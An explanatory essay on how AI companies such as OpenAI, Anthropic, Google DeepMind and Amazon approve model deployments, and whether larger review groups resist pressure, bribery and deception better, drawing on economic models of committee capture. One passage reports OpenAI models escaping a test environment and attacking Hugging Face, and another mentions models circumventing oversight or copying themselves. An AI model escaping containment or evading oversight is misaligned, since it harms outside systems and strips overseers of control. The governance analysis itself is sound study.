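# Do larger review groups resist subversion better than small ones when AI companies decide to deploy a model?

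## How AI companies approve a model, and what it means to subvert the approval

After training a new model, an AI company must decide whether to deploy it, that is, put it to use. Deployment is external when customers or the public get access, and internal when the company's own staff and systems start to work with the model. At the leading companies, a group reviews the risks beforehand and either advises on the decision or makes it. This group may be two executives, a committee of directors or several bodies that review the model in turn. Its members often work for, or owe their seats to, the people who want the model released, which raises the question of whether a larger group is harder to pressure, buy off, mislead or bypass than a small one. No known study compares review groups of different sizes on real deployment decisions. The available evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments,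 and the record of AI companies and of older industries such as aviation and medicine.

Most of the large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and which protections they require before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each capability, it sets a High threshold, at which a model needs strong safeguards before deployment, and a Critical threshold, at which it needs them even during development. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026),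 so parts of the procedure may change. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document of May 2026, refers readers back to the 2025 text on who decides.

### From test results to release at OpenAI

Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release in September 2026, is a useful example because it was the first model the company placed at the Critical level.

Evaluators begin the approval process by putting every covered model through automated tests before deployment. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can add "deep dives", which are attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies, and tests by outside organisations. The results go into a Capabilities Report. For Astra, the concern was cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can,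 given suitable tools and access, discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step.

OpenAI does not state in the framework how many people do this testing, and how it organises them is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which an OpenAI spokesperson denied. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate subject areas are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and the spokesperson said that the research leaders in these areas all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models'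 alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company.

The Capabilities Report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI says the SAG will try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

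The reviewers who assessed Astra had no finished standard for its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs, though the company expected to specify them before it had such a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the company had classified Astra as Critical without updating the framework to do so. Without a finished standard, reviewers have to decide what counts as adequate protection as well as whether the model has it, which leaves more room for persuasion than a written standard would.

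OpenAI's framework does not give the SAG's size or name its members. Under the framework, the company's leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms, which it may renew. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG." The group therefore need not vote, and somebody who wants a favourable recommendation may have to win over only the chair, regardless of the group's size.

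The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to deploy and how much remaining risk to accept. The SAG is advisory, so Leadership may reject its conclusion. Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part, and the company states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

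The last group is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. When it was founded in May 2024, it had nine members, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024): four directors, including the chief executive Sam Altman, and five engineering executives. Its task was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, the company turned it into an oversight committee of four directors, without Altman or the executives. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the new committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. The committee therefore gained power while losing more than half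 its members, which a headcount alone would not show.

The committee's four members were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which makes five if nobody has left. Some members are closer to the business than others. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board, with the right to observe the company's board meetings, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sat on the company's board.

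Under the agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the SSC can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the board resolution that sets the committee's authority nor the contract language on which decisions count as "safety and security". So outsiders cannot tell whether one member can stop a release or whether it takes a majority.

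They also cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee steps in. OpenAI writes in the 2025 framework that the committee "can review decisions" and that the board may reverse them, which reads like a power to step in. The critics' report describes something closer to a right of approval. The difference matters a great deal for subversion, because someone who needs the committee's consent must get it to agree, while a committee that can only step in is subverted if its members don't hear of the problem in time.

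In Astra's case, the public can see the evaluators' finding and some of what followed. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and it restarted the largest run on August 28. When The Next Web looked into the matter in August, OpenAI had not said who inside the company decided to slow down.

### Internal deployment

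Staff usually get a model before customers do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model stays in a sealed-off environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. In that summary, the SSC oversees the whole process, and the SAG may, but need not, check the decision at any stage.

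The written rules also cover internal use less fully. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but among systems used only by staff, it singles out agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend what AI can do. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached the High level in cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California and EU law, applies mainly to external deployment. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

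A public launch also gets outside scrutiny. The company publishes test results in a system card, outside researchers try the model, and competitors look for faults. Internal deployment gets little of this scrutiny, so fewer people could notice an approval that the evidence did not support. If the danger lies in what the model does on the company's own machines, a group that reviews only public launches can act too late even if it makes no mistakes in its reviews.

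### Who decides at other companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the decision to two people in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. They received a report on the model's capabilities and decided whether it was safe to proceed. Before deployment, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The policy did not require either body's consent.

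Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, developers had to write a safety case for a model that reached one of the company's danger thresholds, and a corporate governance body had to find it adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration for AI because they are much more rigorous in aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind named three councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability, but did not say how many people sit on them or how they vote. In September 2025, the company extended the review of safety cases to some large internal deployments.

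Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 described a process with fewer checks. If a test showed that a model had passed a critical threshold, the testing team reported it to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviewed the safeguards and decided whether to deploy the model. The framework provided for no separate safety committee and no special board committee with the power to halt deployment, and the senior vice president who received the report ran the organisation that had built the model.

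In the 2025 versions of these texts, none of the three companies gave a safety reviewer below the top executives the power to stop a release alone. The companies revise the texts often, and these powers may have changed since then.

### Advice, votes, vetoes and the meanings of "larger"

The effect of adding a reviewer depends on that person's powers. An adviser can persuade the decision-makers and leave a record that embarrasses anyone who ignores the advice, but cannot block deployment. A member with a binding vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are close enough. A reviewer with a veto can stop deployment alone. The SAG advises. The SSC can halt a release as a body, but that power does not in itself give each member a veto.

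"Larger" can also refer to three separate changes. A company can add members to one group, as OpenAI did when Christiano joined the SSC. It can have more groups review a model in sequence. Or it can inform more people without giving them a vote. For example, OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

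These changes protect in different ways. Extra members help if the group decides by a vote in which each of them counts, but much less if the chair decides for everyone. Extra groups add more chances to stop a deployment only if each group can refuse. Of the four groups in OpenAI's chain, only the leadership and the SSC (or the board behind it) can refuse, while the evaluators and the SAG supply evidence and advice. Informed people without a vote can't stop a deployment, but they make it harder to hide what happened if they can speak about it without losing their jobs. OpenAI's embedded assessors fit two of these categories, because they are an extra group in the sequence but their role is to provide information.

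The claim that larger groups are safer may therefore be true of one way of enlarging a review and false of another. For example, adding forty informed employees would make a review much larger by one measure, even if one executive still made the decision.

### What counts as subversion

A review group can wrongly approve a dangerous model (a false approval) or wrongly stop one that was safe enough to deploy (a false block). Suppose a company puts forward twenty models, two of them dangerous. Approving all twenty would produce two false approvals, and rejecting all twenty would produce eighteen false blocks. A group that rejects every model easily resists subversion but is of little use, so anyone arguing for more reviewers has to count both kinds of error.

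False blocks are hard to count. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported, and nobody will see what that version would have done in public use. An accident may reveal a false approval, but a false block mostly leaves a delay and frustrated product managers, so people inside the company will tend to feel the harm without being able to prove it.

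Subversion means obtaining an approval that the evidence does not support, by one of five routes. It need not involve a villain, since an executive may sincerely believe that the model is safe and that the reviewers are being slow. Nor is every false approval a product of subversion. Reviewers with honest and complete evidence, and nobody leaning on them, can still get it wrong. The routes are these, each with an invented example:

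- Pressure: an executive tells the chair of the review group that a competitor launches on Thursday and that the whole company is waiting for a yes.
- Reward: a director approves a release because the director's own firm gets favourable terms as a customer of the AI company.
- Threat: an evaluator tones down a warning after seeing the company dismiss a colleague who raised one.
- Distorted information: a team leaves its worst test result out of the report that goes to the reviewers.
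- Going round the group: managers label a much stronger model a minor update, so that it never comes up for review.

All five are plausible at a company with a chain like OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain note that two recent additions to its boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. They see this as a possible conflict of interest, though they offer no case in which it changed a decision. They also do not know whether anyone told the SSC, before the Hugging Face attack, about earlier failures to contain models. As for threat, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote to the SSC and the SAG in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute, but such fear can reduce the evidence that reaches reviewers even if nobody intended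 it to.

The routes to subversion act at different points in the approval process. Pressure, rewards and threats act on individuals, so the number of people someone has to reach matters. Distorted information enters earlier. If the evaluators' report is wrong, the SAG reads a faulty report, the chief executive reads advice based on it, and the SSC hears a briefing based on both the report and the advice. If someone bypasses the group, its size doesn't matter. OpenAI guards against one form of bypassing by letting the SAG settle doubtful cases about whether a model falls under the framework, but someone must first bring the case to the SAG, and the leadership may decide without it anyway.

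### Captured and deceived reviewers

Captured and deceived reviewers look alike from outside because both vote for a model that they should have stopped. A captured reviewer will approve the model whatever the evidence shows, perhaps for money or out of loyalty or fear, and would find a reason to dismiss a test result that counted against it. A deceived reviewer did not see the true evidence and would have voted against the model if they had.

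Capture and deception call for different remedies. A company can counter capture by changing who appoints and pays the reviewers, or by adding members who haven't been captured. Adding members does little against deception if they read the same report as the others, but direct access to the tests helps, as does an outside assessor who repeats them. In a committee of ten that decides by majority, nine members may still judge soundly if one is captured, whereas a single false report may mislead all ten. A deceived reviewer can also become captured, because someone who approved a model in good faith and later learns the truth may defend the decision to avoid blame.

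There are roughly three views on how large a review group should be. The first is that larger groups are safer, because anyone seeking an approval that the evidence does not support must persuade or deceive more people, any of whom might refuse or speak up. The second is that smaller groups are safer, because a few named people who know the evidence in detail cannot shift blame to one another if they approve a dangerous model. The third is that size matters less than power and independence, because ten reviewers whom the chief executive appoints and can overrule offer less protection than one who can block a model without losing their job.

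## The case for a larger review group

The simplest argument for a larger review group is that it is harder to win over, and economists who study bribery have analyzed this in detail. Other arguments rest on secrecy, breadth of expertise and backup. All of them depend on how the group works as well as its size, and AI companies meet only some of the conditions these arguments require.

### The price of a committee

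*A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models a committee of experts who all see the truth perfectly. One honest expert would therefore be enough, and the only reason to appoint more is to make bribery too expensive. Name-Correa and Yildirim deliberately left out the purpose that most theories give committees, which is to combine what their members know.

A sponsor, such as the head of a product team, proposes a project and gains v if the experts approve it. The sponsor does not know the project's value to society, s, which is equally likely to be anything between −S and S. The sponsor secretly offers each expert a bribe b, which the expert collects only if the project passes. Experts differ in their corruptibility, α, the weight they put on a unit of bribe compared with a unit of social value. An expert with an α of zero ignores bribes. Each expert approves the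 project if s + αb is above zero, so a bribe leads an expert who would otherwise approve only good projects to also approve harmful ones with values down to −αb.

If there is a single expert, with an expected corruptibility of μ, bribery pays when μ is greater than S/v. Suppose instead that there are n experts and all of them must agree. The sponsor now has to pay n bribes, because one refusal sinks the project. The outcome also depends on whichever expert is hardest to buy. Name-Correa and Yildirim write μₙ for that expert's expected corruptibility and show that bribery stops paying once

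μₙ / n ≤ S / v.

Adding members lowers the left-hand side in two ways. It raises n, the number of bribes, and it lowers μₙ, because a larger committee is more likely to include someone who is very hard to buy. If one candidate in ten would refuse any bribe, a committee of three has a 27% chance of including such a person, and a committee of ten has a 65% chance.

The number of experts needed to make bribery unprofitable depends heavily on how much their corruptibility varies. In one of the paper's examples, μ is 25 and v equals S. If every expert were equally corruptible, 25 would be needed. If corruptibility varies widely, with many experts well below the average and a few far above it, five are enough. But this assumes that the sponsor doesn't help choose the experts. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and an executive who wanted a compliant group could pick people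 who give in easily.

The committee has to be larger when the sponsor has more to gain, when the project is more likely to be harmful, and when experts are easier to corrupt. It may also have to be larger when the sponsor can easily find out how good the project is, since an informed sponsor spends money on corrupting experts only when the project is bad. AI developers usually know their own model better than the reviewers do, and a major release can be worth a great deal to them, so the theory implies that fairly large groups should review their models.

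Cash bribes are probably a minor danger at an AI company, where a reviewer has more reason to worry about a promotion, a research budget or a job. In the formal model, a threat has the same effect on an expert as a bribe of equal size. The sponsor prefers the threat, because a sponsor who gets the approval has to pay a promised bribe but doesn't have to carry out a threat. If the sponsor can make threats that would cost up to T to carry out, the committee is safe only when μₙ / n ≤ S / (v + T). In the example above, if T equals v, the committee needs eight experts instead of five.

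In the model, though, the sponsor has a limited stock of threats to divide among the members, so each member of a larger committee faces a weaker threat. An executive who can easily dismiss any reviewer has no such limit. When there are too few experts to dilute the threats, Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest shielding them, as courts do when they sequester a jury. For AI reviewers, this would mean giving them jobs and budgets that the sponsor does not control.

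In the same model, a company can manage with fewer reviewers in two ways. It can keep their names secret, so that the sponsor has to bribe the whole pool of candidates to be sure of reaching them. In the same example, one anonymous reviewer is enough if the pool has at least 25 candidates. The company can also make reviewers justify an approval, because defending a bad decision is unpleasant and the bribe has to make up for that. If this work matters three times as much to an expert as the harm itself, three experts can replace five. Secret names would do little at OpenAI, because the leaders who appoint the group know who is in it, so written reasons seem more practical.

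So far, every expert has known the truth without effort. When learning it takes effort, only one expert in the model does the work, and the rest vote yes and leave the decision to that colleague. Adding members still helps, because the sponsor cannot tell who did the reading and has to bribe them all. But the committee in the example now needs 25 members instead of five, and 24 of them serve only to hide which one did the reading. At an AI company, most people involved would know who ran the biology tests, so this protection would probably fail.

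### When the group can approve without everyone

Many real committees don't give every member a veto, as Name-Correa and Yildirim's does, and this changes what a buyer has to pay. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) studied a committee whose members would all prefer a proposal to fail, though only each member knows how strongly they prefer it. A buyer who is determined to get the proposal passed makes open offers of money for yes votes. Members weigh the money against the harm they would suffer if the proposal passed, multiplied by the probability that their vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result.

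In their first example, three members vote, two votes are enough to pass the proposal, and each member's dislike of it lies between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays only two members, each of them knows that the proposal fails without their vote. The buyer must therefore offer each of them 1, the most that anyone could demand, for a total of 2. If the buyer instead makes an offer to all three, slightly more than 8/27 each is enough, or about 0.89 in total. Each member then has reason to think that the other two may pass the proposal anyway, so refusing is less likely to block it and members will accept less.

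For this reason, the cheapest plan in the model is to pay at least about 1.5 times as many people as the votes required, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. The buyer could succeed with fewer people but approaches more because it saves money. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the example of a chief executive who wants something from the board. If directors expect the decision to go through however they vote, small favours will secure their support.

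A larger committee still costs more to buy if the number of votes required grows with it, but the cost rises slowly. When members' dislikes range evenly from 0 to 1, Louis-Sidois and Musolff's results give these totals:

| Members | Cost if two-thirds must agree | Cost if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 6 |
| 12 | 1.91 | 12 |

Making the committee four times as large roughly doubles the cost under the two-thirds rule and quadruples it if everyone must agree. If members vote one after another under the two-thirds rule, the cost stays below 3 for a committee of any size.

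Adding members without raising the number of votes required never makes a committee more expensive to buy, and can make it cheaper. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be an example, since a simple majority was three votes with four members and is still three with Paul Christiano as a fifth. If the committee decides by majority, the same formula puts the cost of buying it at 1.27 with four members and 1.04 with five. The formula treats all members as alike, but an alignment researcher like Christiano may mind an unsafe release more than the others do and be harder to win over, so his appointment may well have made the committee stronger.

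The discount for approaching extra people depends on everyone seeing the offers. If the offers are private, no member can check whether the buyer has paid anybody else, and the buyer must again pay the maximum price for each vote needed. An executive who tells each reviewer that the others have already agreed is trying to get this discount without paying the others, and a reviewer who can ask them is better protected. If a buyer can make each bribe depend on how everybody votes, the cost may fall to almost nothing. The model also applies to punishments for voting no. A buyer with enough power to punish then spends nothing, because everyone votes yes and nobody has to be punished.

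Together, the two papers make a good case for larger groups when each added reviewer can block the decision, but a much weaker one when each only gets a vote in a majority decision. Neither paper tested its model on real committees.

### Secrets

Pressuring more people also creates more witnesses. Suppose each insider who knows about a bad approval independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 14% with three insiders and 64% with twenty.

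The 5% is only an illustration. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate a similar figure in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), using three real secrets that eventually came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI. His most cautious estimate, based on the number of people involved and the time until exposure, was that each person had about a four in a million chance of leaking the secret each year. At that rate, a faked Moon landing involving about 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years. For a secret to have at least a 95% chance of lasting five years, no more than about 2,500 people could know it.

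This estimate has several problems. All three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out secrets that people kept, which makes leaks look more likely than they are. Counting the whole staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom knew nothing about the programme, has the opposite effect. The formula also gives odd results for very large groups, because it treats the probability that somebody talks within a year, which cannot exceed one, as a yearly rate of leaks. Even a conspiracy of a billion people would therefore take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

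Even if the estimate were right, it would not help the case for a larger review group. Twenty reviewers who each had a four-in-a-million chance of talking in a given year would expose a bad approval less than once in ten thousand years. The argument works only if each person's chance is at least a percent or so. That's plausible for reviewers, who have seen the evidence themselves and whose job is to object, but nobody seems to have measured it.

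The chance that someone exposes a bad approval also depends on what happens to people who talk. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he thought that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved, and that OpenAI had not said enough about it. If the dismissals frightened others, as the three researchers say, they made exposure less likely, whether or not OpenAI was right to make them. If the chance per person fell from 5% to 1%, twenty insiders would expose a bad approval 18% of the time, only slightly more often than three insiders at the original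 rate.

Exposure also tends to come after the approval. It prevents harm only if executives expect it and hold back, or if the company can still withdraw the model in time. A company needs only an afternoon to switch off a product that customers use through its servers, but that may be too late if the model has already copied itself or damaged internal systems.

### More kinds of expertise

A model can be dangerous in several largely unrelated ways. A security engineer may recognize that it can break into a company network but miss that it gives competent advice on growing a virus. A larger group of reviewers can cover more of the relevant fields.

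Suppose a specialist notices a danger in their own field nine times out of ten and a danger in another field one time out of ten. At least one of three security engineers, working independently, would notice a biological danger 27% of the time. Replacing one of them with a biologist would raise the figure to 92%, while adding a fourth security engineer would raise it only to 34%. The larger gain comes from covering the missing field, and size matters because a group of two or three people can't cover many fields.

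Specialists may also be less prone to the problem in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, where one member does the reading and the others rely on that member, because a biologist on a mixed committee knows that nobody else there can do the biology. Name-Correa and Yildirim conjecture that combining information and deterring bribery both require a large enough committee, though perhaps one that can decide without full agreement.

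Specialists can help only if they see the test results in their own field and the people who decide listen to them. The specialists do not necessarily need a vote, and OpenAI's outside assessors could supply missing expertise without joining any committee. The argument therefore supports a wider search for dangers more directly than a larger deciding group.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He knew the approval process well, having led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also credits him with the safety reports for twelve launches.

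Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) summarises the purpose as ensuring that a single human mistake cannot lead to disaster.

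Adding independent checks can greatly reduce the number of dangers missed. If each of three checks misses one danger in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one danger in a thousand gets past all of them. But the three may still miss one in ten if they all rely on the same faulty report. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also argued that backups can make a system less safe.

This is an argument for more layers, not necessarily more people. A layer could be a second team that repeats the tests, a system that shuts the model down automatically, or a waiting period before launch. Doubling the Safety Advisory Group's membership would add no layer if the same chair still made its final decisions. Robinson also blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but in a company that "sprints from one launch to the next".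 A larger group working at that pace may not be much more careful than a small one.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. These measures would add roughly the kind of layers Robinson wanted, but they would not slow the launches.

### What staff have asked for

Among people who argue for more scrutiny, Name-Correa and Yildirim come closest to arguing for a larger group for its own sake, since they would add members who contribute no information. AI company staff have mostly asked for other things. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) relayed an Axios report that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were publicly criticising their employers and pushing executives towards stronger safety measures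 and government oversight. Government oversight would give outsiders more power over a release, but it would not put more employees on a review group.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. These changes would not give anyone a vote on deployment, but they would make each insider more likely to speak. The secrecy argument depends on that at least as much as on the number of insiders.

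Some of these researchers would be hard to threaten because they could quickly find work at a competitor. According to International Business Times, competition for talent had pushed pay packages for the most sought-after among them into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and some have considerable freedom to discuss their work in public.

Pay can also have the opposite effect when reviewers own shares in the company. After Robinson's resignation, some online commenters demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The same demand could be made of people who stay and review models. If an approval raises the value of every reviewer's shares, the sponsor does not have to pay for each additional vote, so a large group costs no more to win over than a small one.

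## The case for a small review group

In economic theory, a committee that decides by majority can be cheaper to bribe than a single reviewer. This is one of several arguments for keeping a review group small. The others are that people in large groups study the evidence less, that extra safeguards can weaken a system, and that a few people can act quickly, keep secrets and answer for what they decide.

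### A bribe that nobody collects

The economist Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, described a way to buy a majority for almost nothing. Suppose three reviewers all oppose a release, each would lose 10 if it went ahead, and two yes votes are enough to approve it. A buyer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus 10 more if that vote turns out to be pivotal. Each reviewer then faces three possibilities:

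- Both colleagues vote no. The release fails whatever this reviewer does, so a yes earns a free penny.
- Both colleagues vote yes. The release goes ahead and the reviewer loses 10 either way, so a yes again earns a penny.
- The colleagues split. A no stops the release and leaves the reviewer with nothing. A yes costs the reviewer 10 but brings in 10 and a penny.

Voting yes is a penny better in every case, so all three reviewers vote yes. The release passes unanimously, so no single vote was pivotal, and the buyer keeps every promise at a total cost of three pennies. Each reviewer ends up almost 10 worse off than if all three had refused. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking any agreement they cannot enforce. Private offers, which raised the price in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, don't help either, because yes is the best vote here whatever the others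 have been promised.

Adding members does not help either. The scheme works on a committee of any size and under any rule short of unanimity, so bribing a committee of 101 would cost about a hundred pennies. It fails against a single reviewer, who must receive the full 10 because their vote is always pivotal. It also fails if all three members must agree, because each yes vote is then pivotal and the buyer has to pay 30. By this argument, a single decision-maker resists vote-buying better than a majority vote does, and a large group in which everyone has a veto resists it better than either.

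Nobody at an AI company is likely to write such a contract, but an executive could come close by asking each reviewer for support and hinting that anyone whose vote proves decisive will be treated generously. This would work only if the executive knew how everyone voted and the reviewers trusted the hint. Dal Bó offers the scheme as one explanation for why some American interest groups seem to receive favours worth about 10,000 times what they spend on politics, but that ratio could have many other causes, and he did not test the scheme on real committees.

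Dal Bó also shows that the scheme fails if the buyer can pay only for a yes vote, or only for a successful release. To be sure of the result, the buyer must then pay two of the three reviewers in full, for a total of 20. With five reviewers, the buyer must pay three, so the price again rises with group size.

Individual accountability also helps. Suppose outsiders can see each vote and think less of a reviewer who votes yes, and the reviewer would need a payment of 4 to make up for this even when the vote changes nothing. The buyer now has to pay that amount to everyone who votes yes. By Dal Bó's formula, bribing three reviewers costs 12 and bribing five costs 20, while bribing a single reviewer costs 14. If the payment needed is only 1, a committee must have twelve members to cost more to bribe than a single reviewer. A little accountability is therefore enough to make a majority committee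 safer than a single reviewer, but only if the committee is fairly large.

Open voting works only if the people who see the votes can tell a good vote from a bad one and want good votes. If only executives who want the release see them, a reviewer is penalized for voting no, and a secret ballot is safer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not vulnerable to the pivotal bribe, because its chair can decide alone. The Safety and Security Committee could be vulnerable if it decides by majority and somebody who wants a release can see the votes.

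### Who studies the evidence

Honest reviewers can also fail by relying on one another to do the reading. A reviewer who spends a week on the test results does that work alone, while everyone benefits from a better decision. In a larger group, one vote changes the result less often, so the week of reading achieves less.

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (*Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, 2015) tested this on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of 3, 7 or 13 guessed by majority vote whether a hidden jar was red or blue, and every member earned 100 points if the group was right. Before voting, each member could give up points (8 in the main comparison) to draw a ball that matched the jar's colour 70% of the time.

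In a group of three, if the other two members both draw a ball and vote accordingly, they disagree 42% of the time, and the third vote matters only when they disagree. Drawing a ball raises the third member's chance of being right from 50% to 70%, so the draw is worth 0.42 × 0.20 × 100 = 8.4 points, slightly more than it costs. In a group of seven, the other six split evenly at most 31% of the time, so a draw is worth at most 6.25 points, less than it costs. Members who cared only about their own points would never pay for a draw, and the group would do no better than a coin toss.

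The students were more diligent than that:

| Group size | Members who paid for a draw | Correct decisions | Correct decisions predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 64.5% | 78% |
| 7 | 51% | 71% | 50% |
| 13 | 46% | 76% | 50% |

Although members made slightly less effort as groups grew, larger groups were still more accurate because they had more members. But when the ball always showed the right colour, the share of members who paid for a draw fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%.

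Safety tests seldom prove that a model is dangerous or harmless, so they are more like the unreliable ball, which favours the larger group. But studying the test results may be a much greater burden for a busy reviewer, relative to any personal benefit, than paying 8 points was for a student. When Bhattacharya and colleagues raised the price to 15 points in two sessions with groups of seven, only 41% paid. They did not test a price that high with groups of thirteen.

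Theorists disagree about how much harm free-riding does. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that a larger jury can reach worse verdicts because each juror has less reason to pay attention. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006) replied in a note on the same problem that if some jurors settle into paying attention and others do not, accuracy stops rising at a certain size but doesn't fall. Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that a committee that pools what its members learn has a best size, but that exceeding it does little harm. If the best size is seven, for example, a committee of fifty does better than one of five. This result holds only if the value of each extra piece of evidence falls quickly, which is not true of every kind of evidence.

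So free-riding may often make extra reviewers useless rather than dangerous. A company can also reduce free-riding by giving each reviewer a specific part of the evidence to report on. Guha (2018), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, found that when inattention makes jurors likely to err, they may settle into paying either close or little attention, and that a social stigma on shirking leads them to pay close attention.

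If a company can check how much work its reviewers do, it may not need many of them. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2025) studied groups that can verify the effort that goes into learning, for instance by recording hours or requiring reports, and can share the burden. They found that the best committee is usually small and often a single person. Their earlier *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) instead used payments based on the margin of the vote, and the smallest suitable committee had three members. Both papers assume that everyone wants the right answer, so they leave out the main reason Name-Correa and Yildirim gave for adding members who learn nothing, which is to make bribery more expensive.

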